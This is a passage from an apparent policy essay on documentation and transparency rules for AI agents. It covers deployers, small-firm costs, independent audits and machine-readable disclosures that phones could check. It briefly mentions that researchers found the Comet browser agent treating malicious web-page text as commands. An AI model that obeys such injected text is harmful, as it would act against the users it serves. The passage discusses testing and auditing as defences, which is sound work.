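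Deployers are probably the best-funded readers. A hospital that buys an agent could be liable for its mistakes, so it has good reason to study the documents and can refuse to sign until it gets them. US federal agencies can ask for system prompts as buyers under memorandum M-26-04. But a deployer will look for the developer's faults and not its own. The booking company, for example, would check whether the model it licenses leaks passport numbers, but it has no reason to disclose its commissions.

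A deployer may also see only part of the system. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. A complete inventory would need entries from HubSpot, its customers and the company that made the model.

### Small firms and empty paperwork

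Documentation costs a small company more per user than it costs a large one. If preparing an inventory costs €30,000 (also an invented figure), a company with 5,000 users pays €6 per user, while one with 10 million pays less than a cent. To reduce this burden, H.R. 8094 provides sample guidance, a template, meetings with an FTC adviser and a single three-month period without penalties. These would help with the first filing but not much with later updates. Companies of all sizes also pay to comply with different state laws. AI companies have asked for a single federal rule for this reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

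Narrower rules that based the required documentation on what an agent can do would cost less. A company whose agent can only search could file a single page, while one whose agent can spend money or delete files would have to document those powers fully.

The opposite worry is that companies will fill in every field without making anything safer. Even a true entry can reveal little. According to the Index, HubSpot reported that a security firm had carried out a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but published neither the method nor the results. A regulator who checked only that the "security testing" field was filled in would pass this entry.

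Audits are the usual remedy. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding safety standards, and that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that also combines disclosure with independent safety audits, though it concerns the most advanced models. A useful auditor of an agent would try to make the hotel subagent spend money, not just confirm that the company had filled in the payment field.

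Experts can sometimes find an agent's flaws without documentation. In 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, an agent that works inside a web browser, could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. The Index found no published safety evaluation of Comet, so the researchers had to discover this by testing the product, which they could do because it was on sale to anyone. Testing is much less effective for finding out how long a company keeps passport numbers, because outsiders can't see this.

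### Whether the findings reach users

A traveller choosing an agent is unlikely to know that the Index exists, and most of its entries wouldn't help with booking a hotel. If experts can only publish warnings, many users will still drop out at one of the five steps. But an expert's warning may reach more people than the original document, as app reviews and news articles about Android permissions did. A letter grade like those in restaurant windows works even better, but it is too early to grade agents this way. When Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents by two methods, both gave an agent the same risk category only 46% of the time.

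Experts help more people when they can make a company change. Journalists with a damaging document and a large audience got Meta to change its chatbot rules just by asking questions, whereas most of the companies in the Index didn't reply to the researchers. Academics who can show only what companies haven't disclosed have less leverage, unless a regulator can act on their findings.

### Disclosures that software can read

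Software could do much of the reading instead. Suppose a traveller tells their phone once to avoid any agent that can pay without asking, keeps passport numbers after the trip or earns commission on what it recommends. If every agent published its inventory in a standard format, the phone could check it in under a second and again after every update, and block agents that broke the traveller's rules. The traveller wouldn't have to notice, read or understand anything when booking.

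With invented figures, if 20% of travellers used such a checker, half of the agents that earn commission declared it truthfully, and the checker read those declarations correctly 90% of the time, then for every 1,000 travellers who would otherwise use one of these agents:

travellers protected = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 90

The notice in the earlier example helped at most 6 in 1,000. The 20% is the weakest figure here, and it could rise a lot if phone makers switched the checker on by default.

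Parts of this already exist. AgentRiskBOM uses a format that software can check for missing fields and compare between versions. H.R. 8094 would require a machine-readable format on the FTC's website, although a checker could do little with facts about training data to help travellers. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so software could probably generate much of the tool list automatically. That would reduce small firms' costs.

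An earlier attempt, a standard called P3P, let websites in the early 2000s describe their privacy practices in code that browsers could read. Browsers accepted any code in the right format, whereas a person might have noticed that a privacy policy made no sense. Many sites published codes that were wrong or meaningless, and the standard fell out of use.

A digital signature would solve only part of this problem. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests to websites, which lets a site verify that a request came from that agent. If the booking company signed its inventory, the traveller's phone could confirm who had issued it but not whether it was true. The browser padlock likewise confirmed a website's address without showing that its owner was honest.

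Another company could enforce some entries in the inventory. The traveller's bank could refuse any payment by the agent above €900, so the limit would hold even if the booking company had described its software wrongly. No bank can enforce the statement "we earn no commission from hotels", so the checker would depend on an auditor who can see the company's contracts and a fine large enough to make lying unprofitable.
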